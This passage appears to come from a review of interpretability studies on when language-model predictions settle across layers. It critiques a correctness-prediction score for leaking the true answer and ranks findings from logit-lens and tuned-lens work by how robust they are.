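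Rathi reports another link between settling and correctness, but the study's design is flawed. His score combines how steadily a word rises in the ranking, how early it enters the top 100 and how long it stays in the top ten. It predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability. This comparison is unfair because the score tracks the rank of the *actual* next word, so it already uses the correct answer. For the same reason, the score can't be computed when a model is generating new text. Tracking the model's own top prediction instead would fix both problems.

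### Claims by robustness

The table runs from the most robust claims to the least.

| Claim | First tested with | Also tested with | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictions approach the final one with depth | Logit lens, KL | Tuned lens, top-1 agreement | Well, though the last layer must match |
| Models gather the valid options, then choose one | Tuned lens, ranking | Patching without a lens | Well, but the lens date fails in Llama3-8B |
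| Later tokens of an answer need fewer layers than the first | Tuned lens, first crossing | Last crossing, wrong answers | Fairly well, with one lens |
| Pairs of models agree more on answers in later layers | Logit lens, correlation | Tuned lens | Probably, but the check was small |
| Function words settle before content words | Tuned lens, first crossing | Last crossing, logit lens | The order probably holds, the size of the gap may not |
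| Candidates settle in order of rank | Logit lens, lasting settling | Model with random weights | A weak tendency, partly present without training |
| A memory module makes predictions settle earlier | Logit lens, KL | CKA, removing a layer | Plausible, but untested with another lens |
| Early guesses are mostly common words | Tuned lens, top token | Logit lens | Reverses |
| Responses with more late-settling tokens are more accurate | Logit lens, JSD | KL, cosine similarity | Changes sign on one benchmark |
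| Predictions settle at a particular layer | Any single criterion | Other lenses and thresholds | Only for the stated readout and criterion |
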